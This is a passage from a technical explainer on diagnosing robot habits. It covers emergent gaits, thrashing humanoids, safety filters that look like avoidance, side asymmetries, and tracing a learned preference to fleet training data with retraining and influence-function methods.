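With ECO, BRUCE kept its knees straighter, stepped more lightly and bobbed less. Someone watching might call the robot calm with ECO and agitated with the planner, although it walked at about the same speed with both. Huang and colleagues note that they didn't prescribe these habits. However, both learned controllers also received a small reward for keeping the body near 45 cm high, which favours straight legs too. The experiment shows that the gait comes from the controller, because replacing the controller changed it. It doesn't show that the energy term caused the gait, since training encouraged both learned controllers to save energy.

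Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. They trained controllers for a four-legged robot with and without an energy term in the reward. Every controller trained without it made the robot tap its feet rapidly on the ground, which an observer could easily read as nervousness. With the term, the robot walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s and bounced at 1.5 m/s. But the energy term wasn't enough by itself. When they trained with it on flat ground instead of slightly uneven ground, all ten attempts produced unstable gaits.

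A habit can also come from a part of training that was later removed, in which case an engineer who read only the final reward would not find the cause. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) tilted gravity early in the training of a simulated Unitree G1, as if the robot were walking down a 5-degree slope. They also added extra reward terms, then removed both the tilt and the terms. The finished controllers used 6.8% to 15.2% less mechanical energy per distance than controllers trained without them. On the physical robot, the saving was 16.3% when training also included examples of human walking. Without those examples it was 4.5%, which is within the variation between trials.

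In Helix 02, movement habits probably come from recordings of people. Figure trained the robot's balance layer, System 0, to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human motion instead of writing separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. If the robot always turns on its left foot, the people in the recordings may have done so, or the conversion from human to robot joints may have introduced the habit. System 0 is a network with 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, so an engineer can no longer search that code for a rule about turning.

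In Figure's demonstration, the robot closes a drawer with its hip and lifts a dishwasher door with its foot when its hands are full. These movements are more likely to come from System 1, which sets the targets for the whole body, than from the balance layer. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts. The video therefore can't show whether the robot uses its hip regularly.

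To test whether a controller causes a habit, an engineer can record the policy's walking commands and send them to two controllers in a simulator, with the robot starting from the same position each time. If the robot drifts towards the blue mug with one controller and walks straight with the other, the drift comes from the controller. To check whether a particular reward term caused the drift, the engineer has to retrain the controller without that term.

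### Thrashing that looks like aggression

Two widely shared videos show Unitree H1 humanoids flailing violently. New Atlas wrote that one of them, from May 2025, appeared to show a killer robot going rogue. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* blames a safety tether attached to the robot's head. It cites unnamed engineers and experts who say the balance software did not account for the tether and treated its pull as a constant fall. New Atlas offers the same explanation only as a possibility.

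The other video shows a fighting robot. Its operator, Cix Liv, first wrote that the robot had "completely lost his mind". VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports that he later attributed the thrashing to his team running a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Nobody had independently verified the clip, and some people suspected a publicity stunt.

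The evidence for both explanations is thin, but the mechanism is plausible. A balance controller corrects a fall by pushing against the floor. If the feet are in the air or a tether holds the head, the controller's corrections don't remove the error, so it may keep making larger ones. Huang and colleagues document a milder problem of this sort in the robot BRUCE. Its ankles became unstable on contact with the ground because stiff control settings amplified the effect of sensor noise, and softer settings fixed the problem.

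An engineer could get much better evidence about the H1 by using the same controller to command a simulated one to stand still, first with its feet on the floor and then hanging from a tether attached to its head. If the simulated robot thrashed only when it was hanging, the tether would be enough to explain the movement.

### How a safety filter can look like avoidance

A *safety filter* changes commands that would take the robot somewhere unsafe. Bena, Bahati and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids*, give the standard form:

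choose the command u that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to h(next state) ≥ ρ · h(current state)

The first part picks the command closest to the one the policy proposed. The function h measures the safety margin, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. It could be the distance to a person minus the minimum distance allowed. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the margin must remain after each step. If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

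Suppose a person stands 0.8 m ahead of the robot and 0.6 m to its right, which makes them 1 m apart. The robot has to stay at least 0.8 m away, so its margin is 20 cm. It updates its command every tenth of a second, and ρ is 0.9, so the margin may shrink by at most 2 cm per step. The policy's proposed command is to walk straight ahead at 0.5 m/s.

| Command | Forward | Sideways | Distance to the person after one step |
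|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the policy | 0.50 m/s | 0 | About 4 cm less |
| After the filter | 0.34 m/s | 0.12 m/s to the left | About 2 cm less |

The filter has removed just enough speed along the line between the robot and the person. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) shows that a single condition of this type has an exact solution, so the robot can calculate it almost instantly. An observer sees the robot slow down and veer about 19 degrees away from the person, although its policy directed it straight ahead. If someone often stands near the white mug, the same filter could make the robot seem to prefer the blue one. An easy first test would be to ask that person to stand at the other end of the counter.

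If the person stands directly in front, the closest safe command has no sideways part, and the robot slows to a halt about 80 cm away. It may look shy even though its policy keeps commanding it to walk forward. Bena and colleagues warn that filters can leave a robot safe but unable to reach its goal. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) similarly criticizes filters placed after a vision-language-action model because they can block an unsafe movement but can't propose a better route.

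Filters can also affect which object a robot reaches. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) tests π0.5 with and without a filter that treats every tracked object except the policy's target as a possible obstacle. The filter identifies the target from the parts of the image that the policy weights most heavily. If such a filter mistook the blue mug for the target, it could push the hand away from the white mug that the policy had chosen.

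Other filters keep the robot from hitting itself. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid whose left hand passed more than 5 cm into its torso without a filter and stayed clear with one. A household robot with such a filter might stop its left hand short of a mug on its right.

Comparing the commands before and after the filter gives the most direct evidence. The filter in *VLSA* (2025) changes only unsafe actions, so the two records should match for most of a trial and differ where it intervenes. The engineer can then repeat the trial in a simulator with the filter off. If the robot walks straight past the simulated person, the filter caused the avoidance.

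A human operator can also take the place of the policy. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a humanoid that a person steers while a filter keeps it away from all obstacles except the target the operator selected. If such a robot swerves while the operator is steering straight ahead, the swerve can't come from the policy.

In industrial robots, the record needed to explain a behavior may be on a separate computer. NVIDIA describes a system for autonomous forklifts that uses cameras around the warehouse. While a forklift is inside a trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's own safety functions, which can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles. It reactivates them when a worker steps in or a camera's view deteriorates. A forklift might therefore slow down whenever people arrive, which could look like timidity. Safety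 hardware isolated from the main AI computer makes that decision, so the main computer's logs alone might not show the reason.

### Side preferences and the body

A stiff right shoulder can put the white mug at the edge of the robot's reach. A camera mounted left of centre may show the whole blue mug but only part of the white one, and a narrow gripper may close around a thin handle but not a thick one. Helix 02 has palm cameras that show objects hidden from its head camera. Covering one palm camera and counting choices again would test whether that view affects what the robot picks. Researchers do not appear to have measured how reach, camera position or gripper shape affects an open choice.

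The closest evidence concerns doors. Su, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control*, trained simulated four-legged robots to push open doors that swing left or right, and compared success on the two sides:

asymmetry index = 2 × |right − left| ÷ (right + left) × 100

The index is 0 when both sides have the same success rate and 200 when the robot succeeds on only one. It was 199.96 after ordinary training on one type of door and 12.25 after training on both types. When the researchers built left-right symmetry into the network, the index fell below 2 in both cases. All these robots had the same body, so the differences came from training and network design.

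Chance can also make a robot favor one side. Su and colleagues trained an ordinary controller three times to make a robot turn while standing on its hind legs. The robot learned to keep its right foot in front in two runs and behind in the third. A robot that always leads with the same foot may therefore have nothing wrong with its legs.

Physical robots have uneven weight and slightly different motors. Su and colleagues found that these asymmetries mattered little for pushing doors but more for walking on two legs. In the walking tests, a controller trained on mirrored examples completed 9 of 10 turning trials and coped better with the real body than one with strict symmetry built in.

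In the mug example, an engineer can mirror the scene, the policy or the body. Mirroring the scene means swapping everything on the left with everything on the right, including the lamp and anyone standing nearby. Mirroring the policy means flipping its camera images and joint readings, then flipping its commands back before they reach the robot. Mirroring the body means moving the stiff joint or off-centre camera to the other side, which is easiest in a simulator. The table shows how often three invented robots would bring the left-hand mug. The blue mug starts on the left.

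| Cause of the preference | Original setup | Scene mirrored | Policy mirrored | Body mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy favours blue | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Policy favours the left | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Right shoulder is stiff | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Mirroring the scene shows whether the robot prefers a colour or a side, but not whether a preference for one side comes from a learned habit or a stiff shoulder. Engineers can find that out by mirroring the body, or by mirroring the policy, which means flipping its camera images and its commands. Flipped images reverse any lettering and may look unfamiliar to the policy, so the engineer should check that the robot still picks up mugs reliably. Mirroring the policy works poorly on a robot with one arm mounted off-centre, because its commands have no exact mirror image.

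The engineer can also take the commands from a trial in which the arm stalled on its way to the white mug and replay them on a simulated robot with a healthy shoulder. If the simulated arm reaches the mug, the commands were adequate and the physical arm probably caused the failure. The replay is reliable only for the first part of the reach, because the policy would have responded to new images as the arm moved.

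A robot may also have both a stiff shoulder and a learned habit, for example if people recorded its demonstrations on a robot with the same fault. The owner would then have to both repair the shoulder and retrain the policy to remove the preference.

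## Tracing a preference to fleet data

If robots in a hundred kitchens all favour the blue mug, a stiff shoulder on one of them can't be the reason. The robots must have something in common, and it may be a policy trained on recordings pooled from all of them. In that case, the preference is in the policy but came from the recordings, and anyone who wants to keep it out of the next version has to find out which recordings it came from.

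### How robots share their experience

Researchers traditionally trained a separate model for each robot, and sometimes for each room. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million recordings of 22 types of robot. The Franka arm appears in the most datasets, but the xArm and Google's own robot supply the most recordings, because a few of their datasets are very large. A habit in one of these datasets could outweigh opposite habits in dozens of small ones.

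"Open X-Embodiment" trained a single policy on data from different robots by reducing each recording to one camera view and, at each time step, seven numbers describing how the hand and gripper move. It didn't align the directions these numbers refer to across robots, so the same numbers can produce very different movements. A habit of reaching left in one laboratory's data may therefore become a different habit on another laboratory's robot.

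Open X-Embodiment is an archive of finished experiments, but in newer systems working robots keep adding data and receive the retrained policy. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then had it practise tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. After each round, they retrained it on demonstrations of the task, its own attempts and corrections by people who took over the controls. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on 16 two-armed robots that shared one policy for eight tasks, and reached an average success rate of 95%.

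*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes the largest of these fleets. Its 96 robots recorded 9,834 attempts at packing a phone and its accessories into a box in one working day. Training with the 96 robots raised the policy's success rate from 79.2% to 98.3% on two robots that had supplied none of the data.

These systems are trained to succeed, but their training rules can also favour one of two equally acceptable options. Amin and colleagues' policy learns to prefer actions that lead to success in fewer time steps than expected. If the blue mug takes two seconds less to fetch, practice will make the robot favour it, even if the people in the demonstrations took both mugs equally often. The method also treats every human correction as a good action, so operators who usually reach for the blue mug when they take over will pass that habit on to the robot.

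If a hundred robots run the same weights and all favour blue mugs, their agreement is good evidence that the preference survives different counters, lighting and arms. But because they all run one policy, it is no evidence that a second policy trained on the same recordings would share the preference. Su and colleagues' three training runs produced policies that differed in which foot they kept in front, but robots in a fleet running any one of those policies would all have kept the same foot in front.

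Robots in a fleet may also run different versions of the policy while training continues. The 96-robot system records which version produced each action. An engineer who ignored these records could combine equal amounts of data from a version that takes the blue mug 90% of the time and one that takes it 50% of the time, and report a 70% preference that neither version has.

### When site, object and side go together

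Suppose two sites, North and South, record a total of 10,000 demonstrations of "bring a mug". North records 8,000, always with the blue mug on the left, and its operators always take that mug. South records 2,000, and its operators swap the mugs' positions between demonstrations and take each mug equally often.

| Site | Blue on the left, operator takes blue | Blue on the left, operator takes white | Blue on the right, operator takes blue | Blue on the right, operator takes white |
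|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Across the pool, people take the blue mug 90% of the time and the left-hand mug 90% of the time. Site, colour and side are *confounded*, meaning they vary together, so the totals can't show which one matters. "Take the blue mug" and "take the mug on the left" fit the pool equally well. A more complicated rule fits better, which is to take the blue mug on the left in kitchens that look like North's and either mug elsewhere. A policy that learned this rule would show a strong preference in some households and none in others, even though its weights were the same in all of them.

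*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that large robot datasets have this problem throughout. The researchers compared the images and instructions in 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment with those in ordinary collections of images and text. Each part had little variety, and the images in different parts barely overlapped. They also showed how this can affect a robot. When three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment were told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs in only one of the parts.

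The researchers give a formula for how strongly an irrelevant feature, such as the camera angle, is tied to a relevant one, such as the object's position. For two equally large datasets that share no angles and no positions, it is

strength of the link = 4 ÷ (C + 4)

C is the total variety of angles and positions within the two datasets, measured in bits. More variety within each dataset weakens the link but never removes it. If each dataset has only one angle and one position, C is 0 and the link is 1, its maximum. If each has two equally common angles and two equally common positions, C is 4 and the link is 0.5.

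Removing the link requires the datasets to overlap evenly, with each arrangement equally common at both sites. If the blue mug were on the left in 90% of North's demonstrations and 10% of South's, both sites would show both arrangements. But with equal numbers of demonstrations from each site, a policy could still predict the mug's side from the kitchen's appearance with 90% accuracy.

Xing and colleagues tested the idea on a physical arm by training π0 further on two tasks, each with its own object and camera angle. They then asked the robot to do one task with the camera at the angle used for the other. People scored how strongly the robot tended to do the task that matched the camera angle.

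| Training data | Tendency to do the wrong task, from 0 to 1 | Success with the angles exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each filmed from its own angle | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, with a third object filmed from both angles | 0 | 75% |
| The same two objects, with artificial images from the other angle | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object helped even though the researchers never filmed the original two from both angles. The two halves of the data now shared an object, so the camera angle no longer determined the task.

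More variety in the training data can also make a model generalize worse. In a simulated experiment, the researchers raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero on unfamiliar combinations of task and angle, because each angle identified a single task.

These experiments measured failures to follow instructions, not preferences, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which links large policies rely on. An engineer who suspects North therefore has to test that suspicion.

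### Retraining without one source

The direct test is to retrain the policy without North's demonstrations and count its choices. If the preference disappears, the cause could still be the loss of data, because the new policy had only a fifth as many examples. To check this, the engineer trains another policy on the whole pool minus 8,000 demonstrations chosen at random and compares the two. The results below are invented.

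| Training data | Robot takes the blue mug |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 demonstrations | 90% |
| 8,000 removed at random | 87% |
| North's 8,000 removed | 52% |

Here the amount of data accounts for about 3 points of the change, and the remaining 35 come from what was in North's recordings. The engineer could remove only the mug demonstrations to find out whether they are responsible, rather than North's recordings of other tasks.

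Identical training runs can produce different policies, so each row needs several runs. A thousand trials with one policy can't replace them. If North's data had no effect, three policies trained with it would still all favour blue more strongly than three trained without it one time in 20, by chance. With four policies of each kind, this would happen one time in 70.

The test can miss a source when another source has the same habit. If a third site, East, also keeps its blue mug on the left, leaving out either North or East may change nothing, so the engineer would have to leave out both. A pool of 60 datasets contains 1,770 pairs, too many to retrain for each one.

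There is some evidence that individual data sources affect a policy's behaviour. Before the robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* learned from their own attempts, people corrected them by taking over the controls. On three of the five tasks, training on corrections from only one robot could make the policy less successful than it was before the corrections. The researchers suggest that the policy may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's behaviour. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the operator while keeping the same robot.

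### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates how a policy would change if one training example had more or less weight. It needs only the policy that the engineer already has:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

- θ stands for all the policy's weights after training, and z is one training example.
- ℓ(z, θ) is the loss, which measures how far the policy's action is from the one in the example. ∇ℓ(z, θ) lists how the loss would respond to a small increase in each weight.
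- f is the quantity to explain, such as the probability of reaching for the blue mug. ∇f(θ) lists how f would respond to a small increase in each weight. The raised ᵀ turns this list on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimate larger in directions where the other examples barely constrain the weights, and smaller where they hold them in place.

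The minus sign is there because training moves the model's weights to reduce the loss. A positive influence means that giving z more weight in training would increase f. Removing z from a set of n examples changes f by about −1/n times z's influence.

For example, a policy might have a single weight θ, its probability of taking the blue mug, and be trained on ten demonstrations, six with blue (y = 1) and four with white (y = 0). If the loss is ½(θ − y)², training ends at the average of y, 0.6, and both H and ∇f equal 1. For a blue demonstration, ∇ℓ is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so its influence is +0.4. Removing that demonstration should lower θ by a tenth of its influence, 0.04, to 0.56. Retraining on the other nine gives 5/9, or about 0.556, which is very close to the estimate.

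The formula is inaccurate when all six blue demonstrations are removed, because it describes small changes to the training data and removing a whole site is a large change. Adding up the six estimates gives a predicted θ of 0.36, but a policy retrained on the four white demonstrations would never take the blue mug.

### From demonstrations to success

A robot's success depends on many actions in a row, and the formula can't be applied to it directly because nobody can write down how the mugs and the counter will respond to each action. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, found a way around this. They train a policy on a set of demonstrations, run it for a number of trials and record each trial as a success or a failure. For every action the robot took, they calculate how giving each step of a demonstration more weight would have changed the probability of that action. They then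 weight these influences by the outcome and average them:

score of a demonstration = average over trials of (R ÷ T) × (sum of its influences on the actions taken)

R, the *return*, is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and T is the number of steps. A demonstration gets a high score if it made the actions in successful trials more likely or those in failed trials less likely. The researchers remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add new ones with the highest, and retrain. They used 100 trials for each simulated task and 25 for each physical one, which is enough to rank the demonstrations roughly, since ranking takes less precision than estimating the scores themselves.

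One of their physical experiments comes very close to testing preference. A robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle, and it could either slide the bin or pick it up and put it down. The demonstrations contained two slides for every pick, but the trained policy always slid the bin. When the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin, a change the robot couldn't see, sliding stopped working and every trial failed.

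CUPID traced the failed trials to the demonstrations that supported them, most of which showed sliding. After the researchers rebalanced the data accordingly, the new policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. This showed where an apparent preference came from, and retraining changed it. The researchers selected demonstrations by their link to failed trials, but since the robot slid the bin in every failure, labeling trials as "failed" was equivalent to labeling them as "slid".

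Another experiment had a confound like North's. The arm had to pull a book from a shelf, straight out if nothing lay on top of it and upwards if another book did. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but most of the straight pulls had a white background. When tested against a white background, the policy often pulled straight out even with a book on top, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. Using CUPID scores to choose half of the demonstrations for removal raised the success rate to 84%. A competing method, which learns to tell successful scenes from failed ones, attributed the failures to the book on top instead of the background.

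With 25 trials per policy, these two results amount to 11 successes against 21, a large enough difference to take seriously. But the method doesn't always help. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents CUPID as a way to interpret policies as well as improve them, and interpretation is the more useful of the two for tracing preferences.

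### Larger policies and sets of demonstrations

CUPID calculated influences for small policies, with about 24 million weights. π0 has billions, and computing every influence for it the same way across 50 tasks would take about 8,055 hours on a powerful graphics processor. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about 26 hours by compressing each layer's gradients before storing them, then keeping only the strongest patterns of variation among them when approximating H⁻¹.

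In simulation, a version of π0 trained on the best-scoring half of 2,500 demonstrations did as well as one trained on all of them. Both succeeded 43.4% of the time in familiar conditions. In varied conditions, the version trained on half the data succeeded 17.3% of the time and the other 15.4%. On six physical tasks, training on the best-scoring two thirds gave 68% success, compared with 60% for all the data and 50% for a random two thirds. Each figure comes from 150 trials. The 8-point advantage over the full data could be chance, but the 18-point advantage over random selection is hard to explain that way. The scores evidently contain useful information about the data as a whole, but Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how accurate any one demonstration's score is.

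ATHENA also measures how demonstrations of one task affect other tasks. The mug robot's reach to the left, for example, might come from thousands of recordings of people picking up bottles. An engineer who examined only the mug demonstrations would miss those recordings.

*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of ranking demonstrations one at a time. It arranges the influences in a grid, with a row for each trial and a column for each demonstration. CUPID scores a demonstration by multiplying each influence in its column by that trial's return and adding up the results, so two demonstrations can get the same score by influencing different trials. Suppose three demonstrations each score 2. Two support the same successful trial, and the third supports another. A ranking treats all three alike, even though the first two are largely redundant.

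TUCO therefore separates each column into the part that contributes to the score and the part that doesn't. It chooses demonstrations that have high scores and whose remaining parts differ from those of the demonstrations already chosen. The researchers used it to pick simulated demonstrations to combine with real ones. On three physical tasks, this raised success rates by 65, 35 and 80 percentage points compared with using the whole simulated pool. Unselected simulated data can evidently do a lot of harm, so a maker tracing a habit should consider its simulated data as a possible source.

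### Scoring the choice instead of the outcome

All three methods measure success, and a robot that fetches either mug has succeeded. To trace the preference, an engineer would replace the return with a label that is 1 if the robot reached first for the blue mug and −1 if it reached first for the white one, and leave the rest of the calculation the same. A demonstration would then get a high score for making blue more likely, whether or not it made the robot more competent. None of the three papers tests this, although CUPID's experiment with the bin comes close.

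The labels need adjusting when one choice is much more common. If the robot took the blue mug in 90 of 100 trials, the blue trials would dominate the average, and the score would partly reflect which demonstrations support the robot's movements in general. Subtracting the average label, 0.8, changes the blue label from 1 to 0.2 and the white label from −1 to −1.8, which gives the two groups equal total weight. If the robot took the blue mug every time, every label would become zero, and the engineer would need scenes in which it sometimes takes the white one.

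The blue mug should stand on the left in half of the trials, or the scores will mix the effects of colour and side. It also makes sense to include only the actions up to the first clear reach, because carrying a mug to the table looks much the same for either colour.

The engineer could then add up the scores by site, operator or robot. If North's demonstrations have most of the high scores, retraining without the highest-scoring tenth of the pool should reduce the preference much more than retraining without a random tenth. The scores are only estimates, so the engineer needs to confirm this result before attributing the preference to North.

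### How a slight majority can grow

When robots learn from their own attempts, a preference can become stronger without any new influence from people. Suppose a pool of demonstrations starts with 60% blue choices. The policy trained on it exaggerates the majority. If blue makes up a share p of the pool, the policy takes the blue mug with probability

p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

This is the chance that two demonstrations drawn at random both show blue, given that they show the same colour. After each round, the fleet adds enough new choices of its own to make up half the pool.

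| Round | Blue share of the pool | Policy trained on it takes blue |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 77% |
| 2 | 71% | 85% |
| 3 | 78% | 93% |

A policy that copied the pool faithfully would take the blue mug 60% of the time, and the pool would stay at 60% apart from random variation, so the growth comes entirely from the exaggeration. The formula is invented, but the bin experiment suggests that real policies can exaggerate more than it predicts. Two thirds of the demonstrations in that experiment showed sliding. The formula predicts that the policy would slide 80% of the time, but it slid every time.

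The blue share depends heavily on how the maker manages the pool. If each round's choices completely replaced the old ones, the share would rise from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If the original human demonstrations always made up half of the pool, the share would level off at 75%. The policy would then take the blue mug 90% of the time, like the household's robot, although the people who taught it leaned only slightly toward blue.

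*Learning while Deploying* mixes new attempts with a fixed store of earlier data, which should limit how much a preference grows. The 96-robot system leaves the human demonstrations out of its later training pool and keeps only a moving window of the robots' successful attempts, so it has less data to counter a growing preference. Amin and colleagues restart each round from the original pretrained weights because they found that this helped to avoid drift. Restarting still leaves the robot's earlier choices in the pool, so the new policy can learn the preference from them again.

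Keeping only successes can also create a preference where none existed. Suppose a robot reaches for a blue mug and a white mug equally often, but succeeds in 90% of its grasps at the blue one and 60% at the white one. The blue mug will then account for 60% of its recorded successes. If the next policy copies those successes faithfully, it will reach for the blue mug 60% of the time. With the same grasp success rates, the blue mug will account for 69% of that policy's successes, and 77% of the successes of the policy trained on those.

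The 96-robot system has a feature that might counteract this by finding successful recordings that resemble the last few seconds before each failure and training on them more often. If robots fail to grasp the white mug, successful grasps of it should therefore appear in training more often. With 16 robots, switching this feature off lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%, so how often training uses each recording affects performance. A preference can therefore come from a sampling rule as well as from what people or robots did.

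### Where the trail ends

Influence functions rest on two assumptions that large networks don't fully meet: that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and that the change in the data is tiny. CUPID and ATHENA also approximate the Hessian H, because for a policy with a billion weights it would have a billion rows and a billion columns. These assumptions and approximations matter less for deciding which recordings to examine first than for claiming that North caused 35 points of a preference, a claim that only retraining can support.

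A habit shared by thousands of demonstrations is particularly hard to measure with these methods. Removing any one of them may have almost no effect, because the others would keep the habit going. In the example with ten demonstrations, the estimates added up to 24 of the 60 points that the six blue ones contributed together. An engineer could use the scores to find a suspicious group and then retrain without any of it.

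Both approaches depend on knowing where each recording came from. The 96-robot system labels every attempt with identifiers for the attempt and the robot process that recorded it. If a maker merges its data without such labels, the engineer can still find individual recordings with high scores but can't tell whether they share an operator or a site. Sorting them by visible features, such as the colour of the counter, may help, though it risks confusing the site with something else in the picture.

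When a policy learns in rounds and the pool contains only the robots' own attempts, influence scores can trace a preference back only to the previous version of the policy, which made the choices in those attempts. To trace it to the operators at North, the engineer has to repeat the analysis on the earlier versions and the pools that trained them. The engineer cannot do this if the maker has deleted the old pools to save space.

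An outsider usually can't trace a preference to particular recordings this way, because computing ∇ℓ(z, θ) requires the training example z. A household or university may be able to download a policy's weights but not the recordings it was trained on, which the developer keeps. The training data for the policy's foundation model may be just as hard to get. An outsider can still compare policies trained with and without the developer's pretraining, as Figure did for housework. This could show that a preference depends on the pretraining, but not which recordings are responsible. If the policy without that pretraining can barely pick up a mug, a version pretrained on public data would make a better comparison.
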